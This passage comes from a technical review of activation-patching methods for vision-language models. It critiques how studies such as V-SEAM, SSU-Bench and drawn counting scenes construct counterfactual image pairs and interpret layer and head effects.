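- L3.H0 mattered for both image and text corruption. It connects a word to the matching part of the picture, which Golovanevsky and colleagues call object detection. For faces, it linked "anger" to the mouth.
- L5.H3 mattered for image corruption. It attends away from the object that the word names, which they call object suppression. For faces, it instead attended away from outliers, which are uninformative patches that receive extremely high attention.
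- L0.H11 mattered only for text corruption. It spreads attention away from outliers and evenly over the other patches, which they call outlier suppression.

L0.H11 is an example of a component that patching between paired photographs can miss. A head that averages evenly over most of the picture may give nearly the same output for a puppy on grass and a goat on grass, in which case copying that output from one run into the other changes little, as with component A in the toy model. Swapping a word changes the head's text input, which could explain why only text corruption revealed L0.H11.

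In LLaVA, patching heads at the question token for the right answer had almost no effect. The largest average change in logit difference was 0.016. At the "Assistant:" marker, which comes after the question and just before the answer, some heads had average effects of up to 0.4. From patching at that position, Golovanevsky and colleagues list 12 heads that mattered only for image corruption, seven that mattered for both image and text corruption, and two that mattered only for text corruption. Of these 21 heads, 13 are in layers 14 to 18. One of the seven shared heads appears in the paper as both L28.H2 and L28.H7, and the appendix gives the number of shared heads as six, so anyone who wants to reuse the list should rerun the experiment.

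The weak effect at the answer's token may be compatible with *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that information about relevant objects moves into the question tokens in the middle layers and reaches the last position in higher layers. Patching one head at one token restores only a small part of that flow. The information could be spread over several heads and words, so restoring one would do little while the others still carry information about the goat. Restoring groups of heads at all the question tokens would be a fairer test. The difference could also come from the task, since Salazar and colleagues found that recognition in natural photographs mostly bypasses the question's words.

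Golovanevsky and colleagues found that all the heads shared between image and text corruption in LLaVA perform outlier suppression. They conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image and LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. The evidence for these functions is weaker than the evidence that the heads matter, because they identified the heads by patching but inferred the functions by visualizing which image patches the heads attend to. They acknowledge that attention gives a plausible explanation of a prediction but not necessarily a faithful one. A head that attends evenly to the whole picture can still pass on information about a large object.

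A direct test of L3.H0 would restore only the part of its output that comes from the object's image patches, then only the part that comes from the background. If the head detects objects, the first restoration should recover most of its effect.

### What agreement with text corruption can show

Unlike Zhang and Nanda, who studied GPT-2, Golovanevsky and colleagues had no known mechanism to check their maps against. They instead cite two kinds of agreement to defend using paired photographs.

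Image corruption and word swaps in the question both produced long horizontal bands in the maps for the MLP layers and vertical bands in those for self-attention, while noise produced clearly different maps. But image corruption emphasized the middle MLP layers, while word swaps emphasized the early to middle ones.

Changing the photograph shows where the model processes the picture's content, and changing a word shows where it processes that word. These could happen in different layers, so the maps could disagree even if the image corruption is correct. Agreement would be more informative if there were an independent reason to expect it.

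Using this agreement as a test also weakens a later conclusion. Golovanevsky and colleagues report an overlap between the heads that are important for images and those that are important for text, and take it as a sign that the two kinds of input give the model similar information. But they had already favoured an image corruption partly because its module maps resembled those for text. That choice doesn't guarantee the overlap, since the later experiment tested single heads, but it makes the overlap less surprising than if they had chosen the corruption on other grounds.

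The second agreement is with earlier studies that found the middle layers important, including Meng and colleagues' study of GPT. That study is an awkward precedent for rejecting noise, because the effect it found came from Gaussian noise and was barely noticeable with word swaps. The earlier models also processed only text, and a middle layer of GPT-2 XL doesn't necessarily have the same role as one in BLIP.

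Comparing the importance of the image and the text has a similar weakness. In BLIP, altering the image affected the logit difference by up to 20 percent and altering the text by up to 6 percent, which Golovanevsky and colleagues read as a sign that BLIP relies more on the image. But replacing a photograph and replacing a word are changes of different sizes, and a more drastic replacement could increase either effect.

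The map from the paired photographs may still be right, but a test on unaltered photographs would provide better evidence for it. If the middle MLP layers matter as the pairs suggest, weakening them should lower accuracy more than weakening the last layer, after allowing for the general damage that any weakening causes. Liu and colleagues tested their own noise-based results this way, and the same kind of test would help decide between the two maps of BLIP.

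### Do different backgrounds matter?

The photographs in a pair often differ in more than the concept, and faces with different expressions may belong to different people. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that backgrounds matter little, citing *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023), a study of models trained to classify photographs.

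Vilas and colleagues converted the internal state of each image token into scores for all the classes and counted how often the correct class scored highest. They tested the effect of context in one model, ViT-B/32. In its last layer, the correct class scored highest for 71.91 percent of the tokens that covered the object, and for 44.70 percent after they removed the background tokens from the input. When they removed the object's tokens instead, the figure for background tokens fell from 56.24 to 38.68 percent.

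The 44.70 percent partly supports the reply. It is far above chance for hundreds of classes, so the model can recognize many objects without their surroundings. The drop from 71.91 percent shows that the background still influences how the model represents the object. In another experiment, Vilas and colleagues stopped image tokens from attending to one another. The share of all image tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73 to 0.12 percent, which shows how much the tokens depend on each other.

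The figure for background tokens is more troubling because it means the surroundings alone often identify the object. If goats mostly stand on hillsides and puppies on lawns, a component that recognizes hillsides will help the model choose between "goat" and "puppy". Patching would mark that component as important, and the researcher could mistake it for one that recognizes animals.

Averaging over many pairs removes random background differences but not systematic ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "goat" whenever the photograph shows a hillside, as 60 percent of the goat photographs and 10 percent of the puppy photographs do. Restoring the head from the puppy run then raises the logit difference by 0.5 on average, no matter how many pairs the researcher uses.

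The study by Vilas and colleagues doesn't establish how serious this is for BLIP or LLaVA, because it tested image classifiers rather than VLMs and removed the background instead of replacing it with another. The reply also has a gap, because an encoder can recognize a puppy on any background and still produce different internal states for each one, and patching copies those states, not just the recognized label.

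The inpainting experiment is a better defence because its altered images kept more of the original background than the paired photographs did. The maps still looked similar, which suggests that the background doesn't create the broad pattern across BLIP's layers. But Golovanevsky and colleagues compared only whole modules this way, so a single head could still respond to the background.

Researchers can check the heads from the puppy and goat experiment by pairing two different photographs of puppies and asking the same question about each. Both photographs have the same right answer, so patching between them should have little effect on the choice between "puppy" and "goat". Any component with a large effect is responding to something other than the animal, such as the setting or the pose. Repeating this with many puppy pairs shows how large an effect ordinary variation between photographs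 can produce, and each head's effect in the original experiment should be clearly larger.

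## Editing one region of a photograph: V-SEAM

If two photographs differ too much to isolate one concept, a researcher can instead edit only the part of one photograph that the question is about. Golovanevsky and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion as a check on their paired photographs. Wang and colleagues based their method, V-SEAM (Visual Semantic Editing and Attention Modulating), on it.

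The V-SEAM paper argues that noise and random masking damage a picture without targeting any concept, and that strong noise may produce inputs unlike the training data. Paired photographs and images generated from a text prompt do target a concept, but they may also change the background or the main object. V-SEAM aims to change only the region that shows the property in question.

### From question to edited photograph

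The photographs and questions came from GQA, a large dataset with annotations of the objects in each picture, their attributes and their relationships. Wang and colleagues selected 12,647 yes-or-no questions, with roughly equal numbers of each answer.

| Concept | Categories | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Colour, material | "Is the shirt blue?" | 2,800 |
| Object | Animals, vehicles, indoor items | "Is there a dog in this picture?" | 4,902 |
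| Relation | Position, action | "Is the woman holding the skis?" | 4,945 |

Take the question "Is the object red?", and suppose the photograph shows a red car. The pipeline has six steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites the question with one concept changed, guided by hand-written examples. Here "red" becomes "green". Wang and colleagues checked the rewritten questions and discarded fewer than 1 percent, such as those that treated "bright" as a colour.
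2. A bounding box, taken from GQA's annotations or an object detector, marks the car.
3. SAM, a segmentation model, traces the car's outline.
4. PowerPaint, an inpainting model, repaints the outlined region to fit the new question.
5. Wang and colleagues inspected the edited pictures and discarded about 10 percent, because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the region.
6. They kept an item only if the model gave the original answer for the original picture and a different answer for the edited one. The model must answer "yes" for the red car and "no" for the green one.

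This recipe doesn't fit questions whose original answer is "no". In one example, the shirt is black and the question is "Is the shirt blue?" The rewritten question is "Is the shirt black?", which already matches the picture, so an editor that followed it would change nothing. In the finished examples, the model's answer to the blue-shirt question changes from "no" to "yes", so PowerPaint presumably painted the shirt blue. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to write the editing instructions for these questions differently.

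### What patching found

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. They copied attention and MLP outputs from the run on the original photograph into the run on the edited one and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose.

V-SEAM did not subtract the logit of the other answer, so a state that raises the logits of "yes" and "no" equally, like component A in the toy model of puppies and goats, would still look important. The logit difference would avoid this problem, and a yes-or-no question always has a wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted.

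Patching the image tokens mattered mainly in layers 0 to 5, and patching the question mattered more after layer 15. Wang and colleagues interpret the layers in between as where the models align visual and textual information. As with noise, part of this order follows from the method.

The difference between concepts is more interesting because the method doesn't force it. Object information mattered at about layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations at about layers 9 to 15. But the edits also differ between concepts. Turning a car green changes its surface, while replacing a dog with a cat also changes shape and texture. Moving a man from the left of a horse to the right requires repainting at least two places, so a relation is hard to change by editing one region. A fairer comparison would edit the same red car twice, once into a green car and once into a red van, and ask about its colour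 and its type.

At LLaVA's last token, attention had its largest effect in layer 16, which agrees with earlier studies that altered the image in other ways. Li and colleagues used pixel noise and found a strong attention effect at the same token in the middle layers. Most of the LLaVA heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues identified were in layers 14 to 18.

### Why the accuracy gains do not validate the edits

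Wang and colleagues also used attention heads to improve the models. They found these heads by masking one at a time and measuring the change in the probability of the right answer, because patching every head at every token would have taken too much computation. To mask a head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer.

For each task, V-SEAM selected ten "positive" heads, whose masking hurt the model most on questions it had answered correctly, and ten "negative" heads, whose masking helped most on questions it had answered wrongly. It then strengthened the positive heads by up to a factor of two and weakened the negative ones, as far as zero.

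This raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.72 to 89.48 percent and InstructBLIP's from 87.04 to 91.65 percent. When ten random heads were removed from LLaVA, its accuracy was 84.57 percent. The per-category results show that these averages exclude the questions about indoor objects. With those questions included, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 83.57 to 89.05 percent.

The formulas for choosing the heads use only the original photographs, although an appendix also mentions patching. Going by the formulas, the gains would have been the same even if all the edited pictures were useless. The gains do support the choice of heads, as do smaller gains on other datasets, such as LLaVA's rise from 83.5 to 84.3 percent accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions.

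Masking replaces a head's output with an average over other heads. Each head writes its output in its own coordinates, so this average is nearly arbitrary as a replacement. Masking could therefore insert misleading information as well as remove the head's contribution, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing.

A test of the edits would have to target the layers that patching identified. If attributes depend on later layers than objects do, weakening how the model processes the question words in layers 11 to 15 should lower accuracy more on colour questions than on object questions. As with the maps of BLIP, the test should use unaltered photographs.

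### The comparison with noise

An appendix compares the edits with other ways of altering the same pictures, but only by how similar each altered picture is to the original. Wang and colleagues used the CLIP vision encoder to turn both pictures into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

| Alteration | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
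|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, intensity 10 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian noise, intensity 80 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion model redraws the picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| V-SEAM edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The V-SEAM edits score highest in each column, but an edit that changed nothing would score 1. The weakest noise scores almost as high without targeting any concept. The similarity also compares whole pictures, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch, and some of those vectors could change a lot while the similarity hardly changes.

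Wang and colleagues did not repeat the patching experiments with noise, so their study can't show whether edits and noise lead to different localization results. Golovanevsky and colleagues attempted that comparison on BLIP.

### What an edit changes by accident

To turn a red car green, an inpainting model generates new pixels for the whole outlined region, so it may also make the paint glossier, change the shape of the headlights, or remove dents and lettering. Lighting is harder to get right. A real green car would cast a greenish reflection on a wet road, but an edit confined to the car leaves the reflection red. Editing the reflection too would make the scene more realistic, but the edit would then extend beyond the car.

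Like Stable Diffusion, most current inpainting models compress the picture with an autoencoder and decompress it after editing, which can alter pixels outside the mask. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) notes that these errors are larger for small regions showing rare objects.

Changes near the mask can also spread. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) reports that in the autoencoder of Flux, an image generator, one position in the compressed picture can influence an area 536 pixels across in the decompressed picture, although most of the influence stays close by. The mask also has to shrink to an eighth of the picture's resolution, which loses fine detail in its outline. *Order within Chaos* (2026) reports that joining old and new content in the compressed picture can leave seams near the border, and *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) shows abrupt colour changes there.

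These errors can be too faint for a person to notice, but a neural network may still pick them up, so Wang and colleagues' inspection by eye can't rule them out. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that detectors of generated images responded to areas all over an inpainted picture. Restoring the original pixels outside the mask concentrated the response on the edited region. LLaVA may not react to the same traces, since the detectors were trained to find signs of editing, but the result makes a check worthwhile.

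Copying the original pixels back is still the simplest remedy. *BrushNet* (2024) blurs the mask before copying, which hides the border but introduces slight errors along it. Another option is a model such as RePaint, which works directly on pixels. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports that RePaint takes about 9 minutes to edit a 256 by 256 pixel image on one older graphics card. At that rate, editing an image for each of V-SEAM's 12,647 questions would take about 79 days.

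Even if an edit changes only the car's pixels, the background tokens can change too, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Restoring only the tokens that cover the car may therefore not fully recover the clean answer.

### Three tests of an editor

Researchers who generate counterfactual images, which show how a picture would look if one property were different, have faced a similar problem. They usually have no photograph of the same car in green to compare with. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three tests from the mathematical definition of a counterfactual:

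- Composition: an edit that asks for no change, such as red to red, should return the original picture. The score is the distance between the two pictures.
- Reversibility: changing red to green and back to red should also return the original picture. The score is again a distance.
- Effectiveness: after an edit from red to green, the car should be green. A person or a trained classifier judges the result.

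No single test is enough to judge an image edit. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original picture is useless but gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. V-SEAM's similarity scores have the same flaw. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) adds a test of minimality, which checks whether anything other than the intended property has changed.

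Each test can become a control for patching. For composition, the researcher repaints the red car as a red car, much like the repainting control for the man on the sand. Many editors won't pass this test exactly. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the composition test because it is ill-defined for editors that use classifier-free guidance, which pushes a picture further towards its prompt. With such an editor, a repainted red car may come out redder. This doesn't matter for patching, because the control is meant to measure how repainting affects the model.

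Suppose copying a head from the original photograph into the run on the green car raises the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by 1.2. Copying the same head into the run on the repainted red car raises the logit difference by 0.9. Most of the head's effect then probably comes from the repainting rather than the change in color. For the red car, the researcher should report the change in logit difference, because the recovery score is unsuitable when both the original and the edited picture support the answer "yes".

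As with the man on the sand, the repainted picture can also replace the original in the clean run. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*. To measure how well an edit preserves the rest of a picture, they compare the edited picture with the output of an edit that asks for no change, rather than with the original.

To test reversibility, the researcher can turn the green car red again and use this picture in the clean run. If the localization result stays the same, it doesn't depend on details that the editor failed to restore. This test works best for colours. An editor that turns a dog into a cat and back will probably produce a different dog. Melistas and colleagues left reversibility out because not every change can be undone.

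A model other than the one under study should judge effectiveness. If LLaVA is under study and answers "no" to "Is the object red?", the edit may have worked or LLaVA may have made a mistake. LLaVA can still help check minimality, since its answers to questions such as "Is the object a car?" should be the same for both pictures.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa et al., 2026) automated part of this work. It edited the evidence that a VLM cites for its answer and then asked the question again, without patching any internal states. A program outlined the target, aligned the original and edited pictures, and accepted an edit if more than 10 percent of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30 percent of those outside it had changed. About 20 percent of the edits that failed at first passed after one retry.

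These thresholds are too loose for patching. If the car fills 5 percent of the picture, an edit could pass after changing just over 0.5 percent of the picture inside the outline and up to 28.5 percent outside it. The alignment step also allows small shifts of the whole scene, which is a problem when restoring individual visual tokens because a shift changes what each token covers.

### Keeping only the edits that change the answer

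For a yes-or-no question and a successful edit, V-SEAM's last filter is equivalent to requiring correct answers for both the original and edited pictures, as Salazar and colleagues did with mirrored photographs. Wang and colleagues describe the model as failing on the edited picture, but "no" is the right answer to "Is the object red?" once the car is green.

Edits sometimes fail. If the car still looks red but the model answers "no" because the paint looks strange, the item passes V-SEAM's filter even though the model is wrong. The inspection by eye should remove most of these items but may miss some. Mirroring a photograph avoids this risk because it always exchanges left and right.

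Signs of editing are most likely to distort the results for questions whose original answer is "yes". If the model tends to answer "no" to odd-looking pictures, that alone would change the answer, whereas changing "no" to "yes" usually requires some sign of the property in question. Since Wang and colleagues balanced the two answers, they could have reported the layer results separately for each. A component that matters only for the "yes" questions might be responding to signs of editing.

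The filter also removes questions that the model can answer from several clues. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. After an editor removes the headlights, the right answer is still "car". Dropping such items makes the model look more dependent on single regions than it is.

The missing items also include edits that the model overlooks. Ding and colleagues tested six models, whose answers matched the edited picture in only 58 to 71 percent of cases after a single edit. Their edits and questions differ from V-SEAM's, but the figures suggest that such a filter could remove many items. Wang and colleagues don't report how many items passed, but the number must be below 12,647, since that total includes questions that each model answered wrongly for the original picture.

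Finally, the filter favours items whose answers were already uncertain. Suppose an edit lowers the logit difference between "yes" and "no" from 0.2 to −0.1. The answer changes, so the filter keeps the item. If an edit to another item lowers the difference from 6 to 0.5, the answer remains "yes" and the filter drops the item, although this edit had about 18 times the effect. Requiring a minimum change in the logit difference instead of a changed answer would keep the second, more useful item.

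### Safety verdicts on edited photographs

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) also patched between edited photographs in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, to study where in a VLM a judgment about safety forms. Their dataset, SSU-Bench, includes 60 pairs of images. The images in each pair share a prompt, such as "Can I swim here now?", that is safe with one image and unsafe with the other. The model answers "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe.

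The image pairs come with masks that mark the intended change, but only 14 of the 60 pairs are identical outside the mask. In the other 46, generative editing also changed other parts of the image. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues report this as a limitation but do not name the editing tool. Two annotators reviewed every example and had to agree that each image and prompt was harmless on its own and that the combinations had the intended labels. This review confirms that the meaning changed as planned, but it does not rule out other changes.

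The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The patching used only pairs that a model judged correctly in both versions, which left 25, 15 and 25 pairs respectively. The probability of "safe" had to be above 0.5 for one image and below 0.5 for the other, but the two probabilities could still be very close, and a tiny gap makes the recovery score unstable.

Restoring the visual tokens that overlap the mask had a substantial effect in early layers, but the effect faded with depth. Restoring the final token began to work in later layers. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the handoff layer as the first one where restoring the final token gives an average recovery above 0.5. This was layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B.

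SSU-Bench also contains 57 pairs with a fixed image and two prompts that differ in one word or number, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Their handoff layers were 45, 19 and 26. Because these pairs have no image-editing errors, the close match with the edited-image pairs suggests that those errors didn't move the handoff much. The match is weaker evidence about the early layers, where the model is still processing the edited region.

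In those early layers, restoring the masked region usually did not fully recover the answer. This could be due to the pixel differences outside the mask or to the encoder mixing information between patches. Comparing the 14 clean pairs with the rest would help separate these causes, but at the rates above, only about four to six of the 14 would pass each model's filter. It would be more informative to copy the original pixels back outside the mask in the other 46 pairs and repeat the experiment.

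Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also averaged the difference between safe and unsafe final-token states over all pairs except the one they were testing. Adding this average to the unsafe run in later layers could change the verdict to "safe". They do not state which image in each pair was the original. If the edited image was usually the unsafe one, the average would also contain any trace of editing. They calculated separate averages for the image pairs and the text pairs. Applying the text average to the images would show whether the effect depends on editing.

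They also used the same kind of average to predict each model's verdict from its internal state. At the handoff layer for the image pairs, a state that led to a "safe" verdict scored higher than one that led to "unsafe" in 94 to 99.5 percent of comparisons. Predictions of the dataset's own labels were less accurate, at 75 to 82 percent in the last layer, so the state also reflects the model's mistakes.

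*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* patches activations between pictures of recoloured objects and pictures of the same objects in their usual colours. Replacing the hidden states at every position in one layer changes the model's answer to the usual colour. If those states are the layer's complete output, this result is guaranteed, as it was when Piórczyński and colleagues replaced whole blocks. It therefore can't show which part of the output carries the colour, or whether signs of editing contribute.

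*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* avoids the problem of editing errors by changing only the prompt, so any seam or odd texture is present in both runs. Because the picture never changes, the design can't locate where the model recognizes the altered colour. It can only find the parts that determine whether the answer follows the picture or the model's prior knowledge.

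## Drawn scenes with an object added or swapped

Editing a photograph can change more than the experimenter intended. A program that draws the whole scene avoids this problem because it can draw the same scene with and without one object. Huang and Chang (2025) used such image pairs in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* to study how a vision transformer counts objects. The model has the same kind of layers as a VLM's vision encoder, but it outputs a class instead of passing vectors to a language model.

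### Counting black shapes

Huang and Chang started from a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify photographs and fine-tuned it to count from 1 to 10. They drew 100 images for each count and used 750 of the 1,000 for training. The model reached 100 percent accuracy on both the training and test images.

The images contain black squares and rectangles at random positions. A square fills exactly one of the model's image patches, a rectangle fills three, and every other patch is empty. Because of the rectangles, the model can't simply count black patches.

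The main clean image shows one square and one rectangle, and the model answers 2. The corrupted image is the same drawing without the rectangle, and the model answers 1. Huang and Chang copied states between the two runs, one layer at a time, and measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1". They patched the image tokens and the CLS token, an extra vector that corresponds to no image patch and from which the model computes its answer.

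| Experiment | State copied | Direction | Change in answer | Layers where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rectangle | Clean to corrupted | 1 to 2 | Early |
| 2 | Empty patches where the rectangle was | Corrupted to clean | 2 to 1 | Early |
| 3 | Square | Clean to corrupted | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| 4 | Square | Corrupted to clean | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| 5 | CLS token | Clean to corrupted | 1 to 2 | Final |
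| 6 | CLS token | Corrupted to clean | 2 to 1 | Final |

The first two results are unsurprising, since copying the rectangle's states in an early layer is almost the same as drawing the rectangle. The third and fourth are more interesting because the square has the same pixels and position in both images, so its token enters the first layer with the same values. Any later difference in that token must come from the rest of the image through attention. By the middle layers, the square's token therefore contains some information about whether there is another object. Two photographs wouldn't support this conclusion, because the object would look slightly different in each.

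Images with more objects show that this information is incomplete. In one test, the clean image had a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted image had only the rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's state raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8, counting from zero. Restoring one square as well raised it to 3 in layers 6 and 7, but restoring the rectangle with any two squares still didn't bring it back to 4. This may be because the CLS token collects evidence from the whole image, and the tokens that Huang and Chang didn't patch still came from a one-object image. Restoring all the image tokens at once in a middle layer would test this.

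Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs and say the pattern is general, but they don't report how often each patch changed the answer.

### Where probes and patches disagree

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the exact count from a single token's internal state. Accuracy was low in the early layers for every kind of token.

In the middle layers, the probe on the CLS token was more than 90 percent accurate, but patching that token there didn't change the answer. Patching the object tokens there did change the answer, even though the probes could not yet predict the count well from them. In the final layers, the probes on the object tokens were more than 90 percent accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect. Huang and Chang conclude that finding information in a state doesn't show that the model uses it, and that a state can affect the answer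 without containing information that a probe can easily find.

The results at the end of the network partly follow from the architecture, because only the CLS token reaches the classifier after the last layer of a standard vision transformer. Patching the CLS token there must transfer the answer, and patching an object token can't. Results from the middle layers are more informative. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in those layers, so later layers can override a patch, as may also happen in BLIP.

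The probes must also distinguish between ten counts, while the main patching experiment only distinguishes 1 from 2. A token that encodes only that there is more than one object could change the answer from 1 to 2 when patched, but a ten-way probe would do badly on it. Training a probe to distinguish one object from two would make the comparison fairer.

The probes may also have had too little data. If they used the same 750 training images, each probe had fewer examples than the 768 numbers in a token's vector, so it could easily fit the training images and fail on new ones. This may have lowered the accuracy for middle-layer object tokens, although the CLS probe did well under the same conditions. A larger training set of drawn images would be easy to make.

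### What drawing gains and what it costs

Because the scenes are drawn, the experimenter knows exactly which patches changed, and all pixels outside those patches are the same in both images. The corrupted image is an ordinary input for this model, because a tenth of its training images contained one object.

The right answer is also certain as long as the shapes don't touch, since three touching squares in a row would look exactly like one rectangle. Huang and Chang don't say whether they kept the shapes apart, but perfect accuracy on the test images suggests that ambiguous drawings were rare or absent.

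The main drawback is that the model learned to count from these drawings. Its method may depend on features that photographs lack, such as objects that fill whole patches and never overlap. In a photograph, a patch often contains part of an object and part of the background, so there may be no token that belongs only to the object. The study shows how one model solves this task after fine-tuning, but not how a model trained on photographs would count.

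Results on drawings and photographs can differ even without fine-tuning the model on drawings. In the random-pixel experiment by Salazar and colleagues, the text route recovered every drawn shape but not every object in photographs, so an experiment with only drawn shapes would have made that route look more complete than it is.

Staged photographs are a possible compromise. A researcher could photograph five coins on a table with a fixed camera, remove one, and photograph the table again. The lighting and background would be nearly identical, and the correct counts would be 5 and 4. Removing the coin would also remove its shadow, so a few neighbouring patches would change.

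### A random partner from the same task

The two images in a pair don't have to be nearly identical. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) paired each prompt with a random prompt from the same task that had a different answer. They tested whether a VLM uses the same components to answer a question about an image and the same question about a text. To do this, they compared circuits, small sets of components that account for most of a model's performance on a task. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, the image and text circuits shared only 18 percent of their components on average.

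Four of the five tasks use synthetic images:

| Task | Source of the images | Image prompts for Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Generated with Stable Diffusion, then checked by hand | 383 |
| Arithmetic | Black text on a white background | 1,000 |
| Colour of an object in a row | Rendered scenes from the CLEVR dataset | 1,925 |
| Facts about a person or landmark | Photographs from Wikimedia Commons | 1,265 |
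| Mood of a scene | Generated with the Flux model from written descriptions | 245 |

For the photographs, Nikankin and colleagues removed pictures that gave the answer away, such as a basketball player holding a basketball.

A prompt might show three trees and two cups and ask how many trees there are, while its randomly chosen partner shows four books and asks how many books there are. The number, the objects, the layout and a word of the question all differ, so patching can find components that process any of these. A partner that showed the same picture with one tree removed would come closer to isolating the count. The random partner is suited to finding everything the model needs to answer such questions, but not to finding the components that do the counting.

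How much an image differs from its partner depends on the task. Two arithmetic images share everything except the calculation, while two generated scenes may have nothing in common. Arithmetic had the smallest image circuits in all three models, at 3 to 7 percent of components, compared with 7 to 20 percent for the other tasks. The similarity between partners may have contributed, but arithmetic may also need fewer components, since its text circuits were the smallest or nearly the smallest too.

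### Gradients at blended inputs

Nikankin and colleagues scored every attention head and every MLP neuron at each position in the prompt. Because there are so many components, they used a form of attribution patching, as Batra and colleagues did. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a component's activation changes by a tiny amount. The score of a component is

E = | (a′ − a) × (1/k) × Σ ∂LD/∂a |

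Here, a is the component's activation on the original prompt, and a′ is its activation on the partner. LD is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the partner's answer. The sum runs over k = 5 gradients, each measured with a different input:

input i = e′ + (i/5) × (e − e′), for i = 1 to 5

The symbols e and e′ stand for the input embeddings of the original prompt and the partner, the vectors that enter the model. The score is the change in the component's activation multiplied by the average gradient along a straight line between the two inputs, ignoring the sign. Nikankin and colleagues average the scores over all prompts.

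Only the last of the five inputs is a real prompt. The other four contain 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the original, and the partner makes up the rest. If a visual token covers a tree in the original and a book in the partner, the second input contains 0.4 times the tree token plus 0.6 times the book token. There may be no photograph that produces that vector, and the model never receives such blends in normal use.

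The blends help when a component's effect levels off. Suppose the logit difference equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the partner, so a real patch would lower the logit difference by 1. The gradient at 3 is 0, so a method that used only this gradient would score the component 0. If the activation changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, for an average of 0.2. The score is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is closer to the true effect of 1.

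In a deep model, activations don't usually change in proportion to the blend. A neuron may respond strongly to a mixture of a tree and a book but to neither object alone, and its gradient would still count towards the score. Batra and colleagues used gradients from only the clean and corrupted runs, which avoids blends but can miss effects that level off.

Ignoring the sign causes another problem with random partners. Suppose a component responds to brightness, and patching it raises the logit difference by 0.5 for one pair and lowers it by 0.5 for another. The average effect is 0, but the average score is 0.5. With random partners, irrelevant differences should cancel out over many pairs, but they can't if the researcher removes the signs before averaging. Keeping a signed average alongside the score would reveal such components.

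Nikankin and colleagues did test their circuits with real patches. On prompts they hadn't used for scoring, they replaced every component outside the circuit with its activation from a random partner. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80 percent of the logit difference, after adjusting for the result of replacing everything. This is good evidence that the circuits contain most of what the model needs. It doesn't show that every component in them matters, since a large circuit can pass the test even if it includes unnecessary components.

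### Removing a cue from a composite image

Composite images, which combine cut-outs from real photographs, fall between drawings and photographs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used them to study classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the water behind a seabird. They asked how deep in the network replacing the states at the cue's original location could still undo its influence.

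Their two main datasets provide the parts of each image separately, so making a pair requires no inpainting:

- Waterbirds places a cut-out bird on a land or water background. In training, 95 percent of the birds appear on the background that matches their type. For the altered image, Wang and Lu kept the bird and swapped in a background of the other type.
- UrbanCars combines a car, a background and an extra object, and each of the last two matches the type of car 95 percent of the time. Wang and Lu made one altered image by swapping the background and another by removing the extra object, which uncovers the original background beneath it.

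Wang and Lu then filtered the pairs in two stages. In the first, which checked the images, pixels outside the edited region could differ by at most 1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a separate vision model had to rate the bird or car as nearly unchanged. They also inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and type of edit, and revised the procedure if more than 5 percent failed.

The second stage kept a pair only if removing the cue lowered the classifier's logit for its original prediction by at least 0.5, whether or not the predicted class changed. Unlike V-SEAM's filter, this keeps pairs where the effect is large but the answer stays the same. It also avoids dividing by a very small logit gap. Of the pairs that passed the image checks, 51.4 percent also passed this one, so the results describe only images where the classifier relied on the cue. Thresholds from 0.25 to 1 gave similar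 results.

### How long the cue's location matters

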